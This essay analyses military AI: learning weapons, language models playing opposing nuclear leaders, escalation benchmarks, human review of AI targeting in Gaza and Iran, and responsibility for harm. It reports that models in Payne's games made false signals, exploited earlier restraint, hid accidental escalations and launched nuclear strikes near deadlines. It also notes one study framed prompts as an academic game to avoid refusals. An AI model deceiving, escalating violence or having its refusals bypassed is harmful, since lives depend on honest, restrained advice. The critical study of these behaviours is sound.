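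A continual learning system keeps training on new battlefield data after deployment, so the version that makes a recommendation on Friday may not be the one reviewers approved on Monday. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* adds that an enemy can shape what such a system learns through camouflage, deception or electronic warfare. For example, an enemy who regularly parked missile launchers beside ambulances might teach a system to treat ambulances as a sign of missiles. The article cites no weapon that has adapted this way in combat, so the danger is a forecast, though it follows from how these systems learn.

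The simplest answer is to stop the system from learning while it is in use. Engineers can collect data in the field, train a new version elsewhere and submit it for review before anyone relies on it. This takes time, which an army may resent if the enemy changes tactics every week. An army that cannot accept the delay could let the system learn how to move and hide but keep the prohibitions in a separate part that does not learn, like Arkin's governor. The News Wire article also calls for limits on where adaptive systems may operate, continuous monitoring, and a reliable way to switch them off or reassess them when their behaviour changes.

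Even a system that never learns in the field can change. Its users may rewrite the prompt or add new doctrine, and researchers can now replace AI components in COA-GPT without rebuilding the rest. In Drinkall's test, replacing Gemini 2.5 with LLaMA 3.1 under the same instructions almost quadrupled the number of civilian targets. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that parts of a battle-management system can also interact in ways that corrupt its goals, although they describe no actual case. After any such change, reviewers would therefore have to retest the whole system, including the model, prompt and filters, and record which version they approved.

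## Deception and escalation when language models play opposing leaders

Unlike terrain, an enemy leader tries to guess an army's plan and changes his own in response, as the commanders in Colonel Blotto did. Leaders in a crisis also talk to each other, and whether they keep a threat or promise affects how the enemy reads the next one.

Suppose a leader threatens to bomb a port unless his rival gives up a disputed island. The rival values the island at 10 and would lose 40 if the bombers came. He does better to yield only if he thinks the probability p of an attack is high enough:

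40p > 10, or p > ¼

The same threat therefore works on a rival who puts p at 30 per cent and fails on one who puts it at 20 per cent. If the leader is bluffing and the rival finds out, the rival will put p lower next time. A frightened rival may also bomb first. Software that drafts a plan for such a crisis has to estimate the rival's beliefs, and the plan will change them.

### Payne's nuclear crisis game

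In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, based the two fictional states loosely on the early Cold War. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads. State Beta had 347 warheads and a much larger army.

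On every turn, each model went through three phases:

1. **Reflection.** The model assessed the situation, the opponent's honesty and its own skill at judging both.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next action and said how confident it was.
3. **Decision.** It wrote a public signal announcing what it would do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. It also had to explain how the action fitted the forecast.

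Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's signal or action before choosing its own. Each model could see its opponent's last five turns, and major betrayals stayed on the record longer.

The models chose their actions from a list of 30 options. Payne assigned each option a number, hidden from the models. The numbers ran from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A return to the starting positions was 0, a full conventional assault was 80, and a tactical nuclear strike was 450. The side that chose the higher-numbered action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap. A side won outright if it led by five points. Otherwise, the side that was ahead when time ran out won.

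Payne also added accidents. Any nuclear-level action, even an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving up by one to three options. Only the player who had the accident knew it was an accident. At 10 per cent, a leader who takes ten such actions has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

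### Games with and without a deadline

Nine games had no time limit except a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, which the models knew about. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
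| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and acted with restraint, and its opponents learned that they could safely push it back. With a deadline, it reached 450 or higher in every game. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", ordered a nuclear strike and won.

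Claude did not anticipate this change. In one 12-turn game, it was 3.98 points ahead on turn 11. It interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as weakness and predicted a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities, and won outright. Claude's forecasts were on average the most accurate of the three models', but it had based them on how its opponent behaved when there was time to spare.

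The number of games is small. If deadlines made no difference, randomly dividing Claude's eight wins and four losses between its two sets of six games would produce a split this uneven, in either direction, about 6 per cent of the time. The figure for GPT-5.2 is also about 6 per cent. The two results are not independent, since three of Claude's four losses with a deadline were against GPT-5.2.

The games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, the models were told that a nuclear attack was imminent and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that defeat meant the end of their government and that they had to consider every option. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. The mineral contest best isolates the effect of a deadline, because its prompt contained no reference to nuclear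 weapons or national survival. GPT-5.2 still reached the nuclear-strike levels in both of its mineral games and won both, though two games are a small sample.

### Signals that did not match actions

Payne counted a signal as honest if the action came within 50 points of it. By that measure, GPT-5.2 matched its signals 75 per cent of the time, Claude 72 per cent and Gemini 50 per cent. When GPT-5.2 departed from its signals, it more often did less than it had announced, while Claude more often went further than it had announced.

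How often Claude's actions matched its signals also varied with the stakes. At low levels, 84 per cent matched. Between 200 and 500 points, 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced, and above 500 points, 60 per cent went further. On the last turn of one game, it announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175), then threatened the enemy's cities (850). Payne reads this pattern as a strategy of building trust while little is at stake and exploiting it later.

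Some of the pattern may come from the scale, which places the conventional options close together and the nuclear ones far apart. If Payne applied the 50-point rule at every level, a leader who announces a formal protest (3) and then sends troops across the border (50) would count as honest, while one who announces the forward deployment of nuclear weapons (175) and then sets one off as a demonstration (250) would count as deceptive. Claude would therefore look less honest at the nuclear levels even if its habits never changed.

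Neither player sees the other's signal before acting, so a false signal cannot mislead anyone on the turn it is made and can only affect the sender's reputation. In one of Payne's main examples, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched a devastating attack on Gemini. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 signalled and chose 725, a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, but an accident raised the action to 1,000. Payne lists the signal as 725 and the action as 1,000. GPT-5.2's earlier restraint misled Gemini, which had dismissed its warnings as a bluff, but that does not show that GPT-5.2 planned the surprise.

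Payne calls the deception spontaneous. Nobody told the models to lie, but the game had them enter their signal and their action separately, and it described Beta's leader as cunning and unpredictable. Claude, playing Beta against itself, wrote about its "unpredictable reputation", which came from that description. Payne counters that every model played both leaders and kept its own habits in either role. The games are good evidence that, when the rules allow it, language models can make false announcements and reason about how an enemy will interpret them. Payne did not test whether a model will deceive the people it works for.

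### What the 95 per cent counts

News reports of the study often said the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Payne uses that figure (20 of 21 games) for two different things.

- In 95 per cent of games, both sides reached 125 points or more, which covers nuclear signalling such as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. At least one side did so in all 21 games.
- In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached 450 or more, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use.

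The second category is broader than its name suggests because it includes two options that are only threats, a threat to destroy the enemy's cities (850) and a final warning (950). Payne reports that leaders made such threats three times when nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games and no strike followed in any of them, only 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent, involved actual use. Some strikes may also have been accidents, since a threat at 350 becomes a strike if it moves up one option.

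The two meanings soon got mixed up. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the first meaning in its headline and quotes Payne using the second. Tom's Hardware's *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of AI war games* reports only the second.

The figure also counts games rather than individual decisions. Payne lists 28 choices of 450 or more that were followed by another turn. Even if both leaders had also chosen 450 or more on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 decisions, or about 11 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on turn 4 of the scenario that warned of an imminent attack. In the other two cases, accidents raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to all-out war.

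### Why no model gave ground

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose any of them in 21 games, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

Payne suggests that training may have made surrender hard for the models to learn, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points to the models' training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, governments publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, and little has been written about how to accept defeat. Both explanations are plausible but untested.

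The rules of the game provide a simpler explanation. The more aggressive side gained territory, so a side that made a concession lost territory and got nothing in return. In several scenarios, the models were also told that backing down would lead allies to desert them or rivals to challenge them everywhere. A nuclear attack on the enemy's cities could win the game, because the rules treated it as mutual destruction only if both sides attacked on the same turn. Attacking on the last turn was safer still, since the enemy had no later turn in which to retaliate. Nuclear combat damaged both sides' forces, but deaths did not affect the score. GPT-5.2's behaviour near a deadline may therefore have been a correct response to a badly designed scoring system. Running the same games with a heavy penalty for civilian deaths and a reward for ending the crisis would test this.

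Payne also found that threats seldom worked. Opponents took a milder action on the next turn after 77 (27 per cent) of 285 explicit warnings of the form "if you do this, I will do that". He does not report how often opponents took a milder action without being threatened, so the threats may have helped a little, done nothing or made matters worse.

Payne's game had no human players. He contrasts the models with human leaders, who have not used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but those leaders risked losing real cities. Officers or students playing for territory under the same rules might also have used nuclear weapons.

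### The studies of 2024

Language models had already escalated in simpler games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, again without human players. In each simulation, one model played eight invented nations for 14 days and chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. For each model, they ran ten simulations from a neutral start, ten from an invasion and ten from a cyber-attack. All five models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model that had not been trained on people's ratings of its answers, escalated most severely.

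In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave national-security experts and players simulated by language models the same two-move crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The simulated players' aggressiveness depended on the model and on whether the researchers had it write out a discussion among the players or only state the team's moves. Payne's summary, that the models were significantly more aggressive than people, omits how much the result changed with the method. The game had no nuclear options, so its human results cannot serve as the baseline that Payne's game lacks.

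### Signs of restraint

A small change in the instructions can reduce escalation considerably. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral version of the game by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Its average escalation score was 6.37. When the model had to write private notes on ways to de-escalate before it acted, the score fell to 2.76 and nuclear attacks stopped. Making its output less random also lowered the score, to 3.33.

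Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But their experiment did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, and the same model with the same instructions played every nation. A restrained nation never met an opponent ready to exploit its restraint, whereas GPT-5.2 lost its games without a deadline to opponents that did exploit its restraint.

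Newer models vary widely in how readily they recommend a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine of them to advise a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a game against an enemy that could not retaliate. The prompt told them their leaders expected to win, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory. Each model answered every version of the prompt 30 times. When the state was already certain to win without a launch, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended one in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 40 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 did so every time. When the state was certain to lose without a launch, Opus recommended one 90 per cent of the time.

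Sonnet's rate also changed with language, falling from 40 per cent to zero when the prompt was in Japanese. Telling the model to reason in English, which it was presumably already doing, raised the rate to 93 per cent. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Refusal is also a form of restraint, so this framing removed some of what a safety test should measure.

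GPT-5.2 was the cautious model in Payne's open-ended games but among the most ready to launch in Touchent's test. Part of the reason may be that Touchent asked only about the last move, and GPT-5.2 was also aggressive on the last move in Payne's games. Whatever the reason, a military staff cannot assume a model is safe because it was cautious in a different game.

The largest of these tests, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used real countries. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. Half of the scenarios were about escalation, with five choices that ranged from doing nothing to using nuclear weapons. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers to the escalation scenarios, and almost all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often,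 but in only 1.9 per cent of answers. It was also the model most likely to choose no escalation, at 58 per cent.

That figure is much lower than Payne's 95 per cent partly because it is a share of decisions, whereas Payne's counts games. Those games averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both players. If each decision had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, 45 per cent of games would include it (1 − 0.981³¹). This is only a rough comparison, because real decisions in a crisis are not independent and one strike makes the next more likely.

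Leo Keay simulated specific crises, such as a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, and also found more restraint than Payne did. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, he writes that nuclear use was usually limited and that stalemates, pauses and bargaining were the most common outcomes. Keay made his model explicitly weigh escalation against restraint, which may partly explain the difference, and he gives no rates to compare with Payne's.

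### A model that advises and a model that decides

Payne says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of those decisions. The results are more relevant to models that write the options and forecasts a leader reads.

An adviser can do harm by leaving out an option. A leader who asks for five options and receives five levels of pressure may not notice that none offers the enemy a way out. Payne's models ignored concessions that were listed among their options, so a staff should not count on a model to suggest one unprompted. The staff could require every set of options to include at least one concession and an honest message to send if a strike happens by accident.

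The wording of a request can also determine a model's answer. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. If a staff asks only once and mentions that the president must decide by midnight, it cannot tell whether the recommendation came from the crisis, the deadline or chance. Asking several times, with and without the deadline, would at least show how much the advice varies.

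Some of the reasoning that failed in Payne's games would still have been useful as advice. Shortly before one of GPT-5.2's attacks, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike. Gemini then predicted a threat rather than a strike, and acted on that prediction. A human leader who read both the warning and the prediction could still have put the forces on alert.

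Panda and Reddie would give models this kind of supporting role, such as helping human players think through what an enemy might do. They argue that we can learn about models from games between them, but not about how people fight wars. This is a sound objection to using Payne's results to predict a human crisis, but it would weaken if governments on both sides came to rely on such software, because each leader would then also need to know how the other's software behaves under pressure.

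## How commanders review and approve machine recommendations

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded U.S. forces in the war with Iran, promised that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, DefenseScoop reported. How much protection this offers depends on what those people can see and check, how much time they have, and what happens to them if they refuse.

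### The approval step

A commander rarely sees the raw evidence. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) explains that the Maven Smart System, the U.S. military's main targeting platform, combines satellite images, sensor data and reports on enemy forces into one picture. When an operator spots a threat, the software evaluates the available weapons and gives the commander options. The commander can compare these options but cannot tell whether the software left out a report.

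A summary can also hide where a conclusion came from. According to the NZ Herald, Israeli intelligence reports for senior leaders did not indicate how the army had derived its information. A leader who doesn't know that a program produced a conclusion can't allow for the program's weaknesses.

An officer can quickly check some claims in a machine recommendation by comparing coordinates with a recent photograph, looking up a missile's range or confirming that a building is not on the list of protected sites. Other claims take hours to check. If software concludes from phone records that a man belongs to an armed group, the officer would have to repeat much of the analysis to confirm it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that humans must make the legal decision about whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, although they may take the software's estimates into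 account.

Refusing a recommendation has a cost, because the target may be genuine. Let p be the probability that it is, M the value of hitting a genuine target and H the harm of hitting a wrong one. Approval makes sense only if

pM > (1 − p)H, or p > H / (M + H)

If a mistaken attack does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the officer should approve an attack only when more than 90 per cent sure that it is correct.

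Wrongly rejecting a target may have quite different personal consequences for an officer than wrongly approving one. If an officer rejects a target that turns out to be real and kills someone the next day, superiors will want an explanation. A mistaken approval may take months to come to light, and the officer can partly blame the software. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* argues that pressure from superiors to keep up with the software also leaves little time for review, which may cause errors of judgement. However, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which would make it easier to reject a target.

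Shereshevsky (2026), a legal scholar, points out in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. An army whose analysts find 100 targets a year leaves most lawful targets alone without anyone deciding to spare them. With software that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year, an army with enough weapons can attack far more unless somebody refuses. Shereshevsky worries that destruction could grow enormously without a single illegal attack. He presents this as a theoretical argument and says nobody knows whether armies without such software would destroy less.

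### Judging a plan that looks wrong

An experienced officer often senses that a plan is bad before working out why. This sense is much less useful for judging a creative plan, which may look wrong to the officer even when it is sound.

A commander's objection is weaker evidence that a plan is bad if the commander objects to almost anything unfamiliar. Suppose half of the plans that reach a commander are bad, whether familiar or unfamiliar. Among familiar plans, the commander objects to 80 of every 100 bad ones and 10 of every 100 good ones, so 80 of 90 objections (89 per cent) are to bad plans. Among unfamiliar plans, the commander objects to 90 of every 100 bad ones and 80 of every 100 good ones, so 90 of 170 objections (53 per cent) are to bad plans, which is little better than chance.

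A commander could rely on the software's record instead, but a useful record needs many cases. A system that fails one time in ten still has about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 28 times in a row (0.9²⁸). A brigade might see only two or three creative plans in a whole campaign.

Another answer is to require commanders to understand how the software works. A commentator quoted in War on the Rocks wants them to know what data it uses, where that data came from and the logic of its algorithms. That would help them spot a bad source, but a commander who fully understood reinforcement learning still wouldn't know whether a particular march through a marsh would work. Commanders also approve plans from subordinates whose thinking they can't inspect, but they can question a subordinate, and a good one will defend a sound plan. A language model can answer questions too, but its explanation may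 not match the process that produced the plan, and the models the War College examined tended to change their answers when challenged.

A more practical approach is to break the plan into claims that people can test using ordinary experience. If the software recommends sending a battalion through a marsh, an engineer can test whether the ground will bear the vehicles, a supply officer can calculate the fuel, and scouts can find out whether the enemy watches the far side. None of them has to judge the whole plan. The remaining claim is usually a guess about how the enemy will react, which nobody can check in advance. The commander can limit the harm from a wrong guess by sending one company first and keeping enough troops back for a conventional attack, although the first company may alert the enemy.

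### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice despite good evidence for following it. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the crews' standard practice favoured the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

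*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both tendencies with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture and some features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The researchers randomly described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomly made the advice right or wrong.

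People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. Harder rounds also led to more switching, while people who had done well in practice switched less.

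Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, however, because it was right to switch when the AI's advice was correct and the participant's first answer was wrong. The curve shows how readily people changed their minds, and only indirectly how often the AI misled them. The figure of 16 per cent is also less certain than the others, because only 25 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

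In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 members of the public in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of decisions and the public in 18.2 per cent, after adjustments for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public.

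This is good news for armies, but the experiment can't show that military training was the reason. Kahn and colleagues did not assign people to training at random, and they ran the two surveys three years apart. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, who would have scored about 50 per cent by guessing. The adjustment for practice scores reduces this problem but may not remove it.

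The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but that figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, which gave 1,592 rounds for the public. Yet if 702 people each had five easier rounds, and 45 per cent of those rounds included AI advice, there would be only about 1,580 rounds with advice in total. The count therefore appears to include people who kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed, and so to treat agreement as aversion.

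*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a more realistic task. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in all. The abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause a lot of collateral damage. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference disappeared when they received more detailed information.

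The comparison shows whose recommendations soldiers prefer, but not whether they can tell good recommendations from bad ones. A reviewer who approves 70 per cent of an AI's targets and 80 per cent of an analyst's may still approve most of the AI's mistakes. Soldiers in an experiment also don't face pressure from a superior waiting for the next target.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment in which 81 trainee officers imagined controlling a remote gun that protected a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with an object such as a rifle or a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had AI-style labels on the objects, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how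 often the trainees made the right decision.

The trainees could see the rifle or camera for themselves, and the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. A commander who reads that a man scored high based on his phone records has nothing comparable to look at. The experiment also had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect.

The aircraft experiments also differ from a real headquarters in that participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. A commander usually sees the software's recommendation first, as the team in the War College wargame did. None of these experiments asked officers to judge a whole course of action, let alone a creative one.

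### From software errors to mistaken attacks

The number of mistaken attacks depends on both the software and the reviewer. Suppose the software proposes N targets, a share e of them wrong, and the reviewer catches a share d of the wrong ones. Then

wrong targets approved = N × e × (1 − d)

For 1,000 proposed targets, and a reviewer who never rejects a correct one, the results are:

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
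|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 90 | 9.1% |
| 2% | 90% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 2% | 50% | 10 | 1.0% |
| 2% | 10% | 18 | 1.8% |

An inattentive reviewer could easily let through as many errors from software that is wrong 2 per cent of the time as a careful reviewer would from software that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct targets in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

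The number of wrong targets approved also depends on how many proposals an army reviews. If 1 per cent of proposals are wrong and get past the reviewer, an army that considers 100 targets a year will approve one wrong target a year, while an army that considers 50 a day will approve about 183. Halving the error rate would still leave about 91 a year.

### Training, explanations and second reviewers

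Training in AI probably helps officers judge when to trust it, but the evidence is indirect. The West Point results and the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found are both consistent with this. A stronger test would be to train some officers but not others and compare how many planted errors each group catches.

Explanations of a machine's recommendations may help or mislead the officers reviewing them. In the Israeli experiment, explanations reduced algorithm aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluations. But an explanation that makes officers approve more targets improves the review only if they approve more of the right ones. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs work better when they encourage users to verify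 the output independently.

A second reviewer helps more when working independently. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80 per cent of errors. If the second reviewer doesn't know what the first decided and uses different sources, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If the second sees the first's approval and catches only 20 per cent of the remaining errors, they miss 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent. If both rely on the same outdated map, they may miss every error that comes from it.

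A staff could measure how well its reviewers detect errors by adding known errors to the target list and counting how many they catch, with safeguards to remove any they miss before an attack. Reviewers could also record their own assessment before seeing the software's. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* recommends mandatory ways to override the software, but these help only if officers have the time and evidence to disagree with it.

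Reviewing machine recommendations takes time. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes an ideal in which AI takes over technical detail and frees people for higher-level decisions, including compliance with the law of war. That works only if commanders use the time they save for review, but they could use it to attack more targets instead.

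### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The best-known dispute about human review concerns the Israeli army's use of AI in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In 2024 Responsible Statecraft summarised reports by +972 Magazine on two systems, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel helped find houses that militants used. Lavender scored every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on the likelihood of being a militant. Another program alerted soldiers when a suspect returned home. The Israeli army replied that +972 had exaggerated the role and impact of these tools.

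*Black Box Warfare* repeats reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. A reader of Schneier's blog noticed the contrast with the study's finding of algorithm aversion and wondered whether the soldiers had behaved differently because researchers were watching. One person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need about 12,300 hours, or roughly six years of 40-hour weeks, at 20 minutes each.

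Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a soldier who approved a weak recommendation may have been following the rules, and any mistake was in the rules, where an experiment on individual soldiers would not detect it.

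The threshold matters a great deal when a system scores a whole population. Suppose it scores 100,000 people, 2,000 of whom are fighters, and the threshold flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else. The system classifies 98.8 per cent of people correctly, but it flags 1,800 fighters and 980 civilians, so 35 per cent of the people on its list are civilians. A reviewer who only confirms that each score is above the threshold will catch none of those errors. These numbers are invented, and neither Lavender's actual error rate nor the time reviewers spent on each target is reliably known.

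### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began large-scale attacks on Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* says U.S. forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. India TV's *How US military used AI to attack Iran and hit 1,000 targets*, which relays a Washington Post report, says Maven helped choose the targets and AI also helped assess the results of strikes.

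Attacking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means attacking an average of one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because several teams could have worked at once. If 20 teams had reviewed different targets around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target.

A staff can study fixed sites such as airfields long before a war, which changes the figure again. Suppose the 20 teams had already reviewed 800 of the 1,000 targets and needed only five minutes to check that nothing had changed at each. That would take 4,000 of their 28,800 team-minutes and leave 124 minutes for each of the other 200. But if one commander had to approve every target personally on the day, the commander would still have only 86 seconds for each, however many teams had worked on it.

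The available accounts do not give the number of review teams, the share of targets reviewed before the war or the time spent on each, so the headline figure can't show whether review was careful. The pace later slowed to between 300 and 500 targets a day, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies estimate cited by Newsmax. At 400 a day, 20 teams working around the clock would have had 72 minutes per target.

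Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, write that a U.S. Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Many of the 2,000 may also have noticed mistakes as they worked, so an army that keeps only 20 has to replace those informal checks with deliberate ones.

There is little evidence on whether AI has made strikes more accurate. The totals for Iran include targets struck but not mistakes. This gap became harder to ignore after the deadly strike on a school in Minab (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examined early U.S. use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after AI was introduced, although the timing alone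 does not prove that AI caused the increase.

The accounts of Gaza and Iran describe software that sorted data, proposed and ranked targets, and matched weapons to them. None documents a creative strategy, though one could have been kept secret. The work officials and reporters describe is a faster version of what human targeting staffs already did.

Even a perfect review of all 13,000 targets would have checked only whether each strike was justified, not whether destroying the targets would win the war. Steven Feldstein, a former U.S. official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), said the systems mainly served to generate as many valuable targets as possible and did not address whether more strikes lead to victory. Feldstein thought leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking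 U.S. forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz, although Cooper maintained that U.S. forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days.

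## Who is responsible for harm from a machine-made plan

A machine-made plan can get the wrong people killed even when everyone who handled it did roughly what the army asked. The officer who approved it may not have known of the danger, the programmers may never have heard of the place where people died, and nobody can put software on trial. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. It is easier to judge whether such gaps exist, and how wide they are, by looking at a particular plan.

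### A power cut and a hospital

Suppose an enemy battalion has dug into a town of 40,000 people, and a brigade has orders to drive it out. The staff drafts two assaults, both of which would mean fighting from street to street. The enemy uses the town's electricity to charge its drones and run its headquarters, so the brigade's planning system instead recommends destroying the transformers at a substation three kilometres outside the town. It predicts that most of the battalion will come out to retake the site and restore the power, and that the brigade can ambush it on open ground.

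The commander has twelve hours to decide. She asks several questions about the ambush and approves the plan. The brigade defeats the battalion in an hour, and nobody fires a shot inside the town.

That night six patients on ventilators die in the town's hospital. The hospital is on the system's list of protected sites, so the software could not propose an attack on it. The same database lists a backup generator for the hospital, but that entry is two years old. The generator has since broken down, and nobody on the staff checked.

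### The argument for a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004, in an article about machines that learn. In 2007 another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, applied the idea to autonomous weapons in an article called "Killer Robots". Put together, their argument runs like this:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if that person could have known what was likely to happen (the knowledge condition) and could have prevented it (the control condition).
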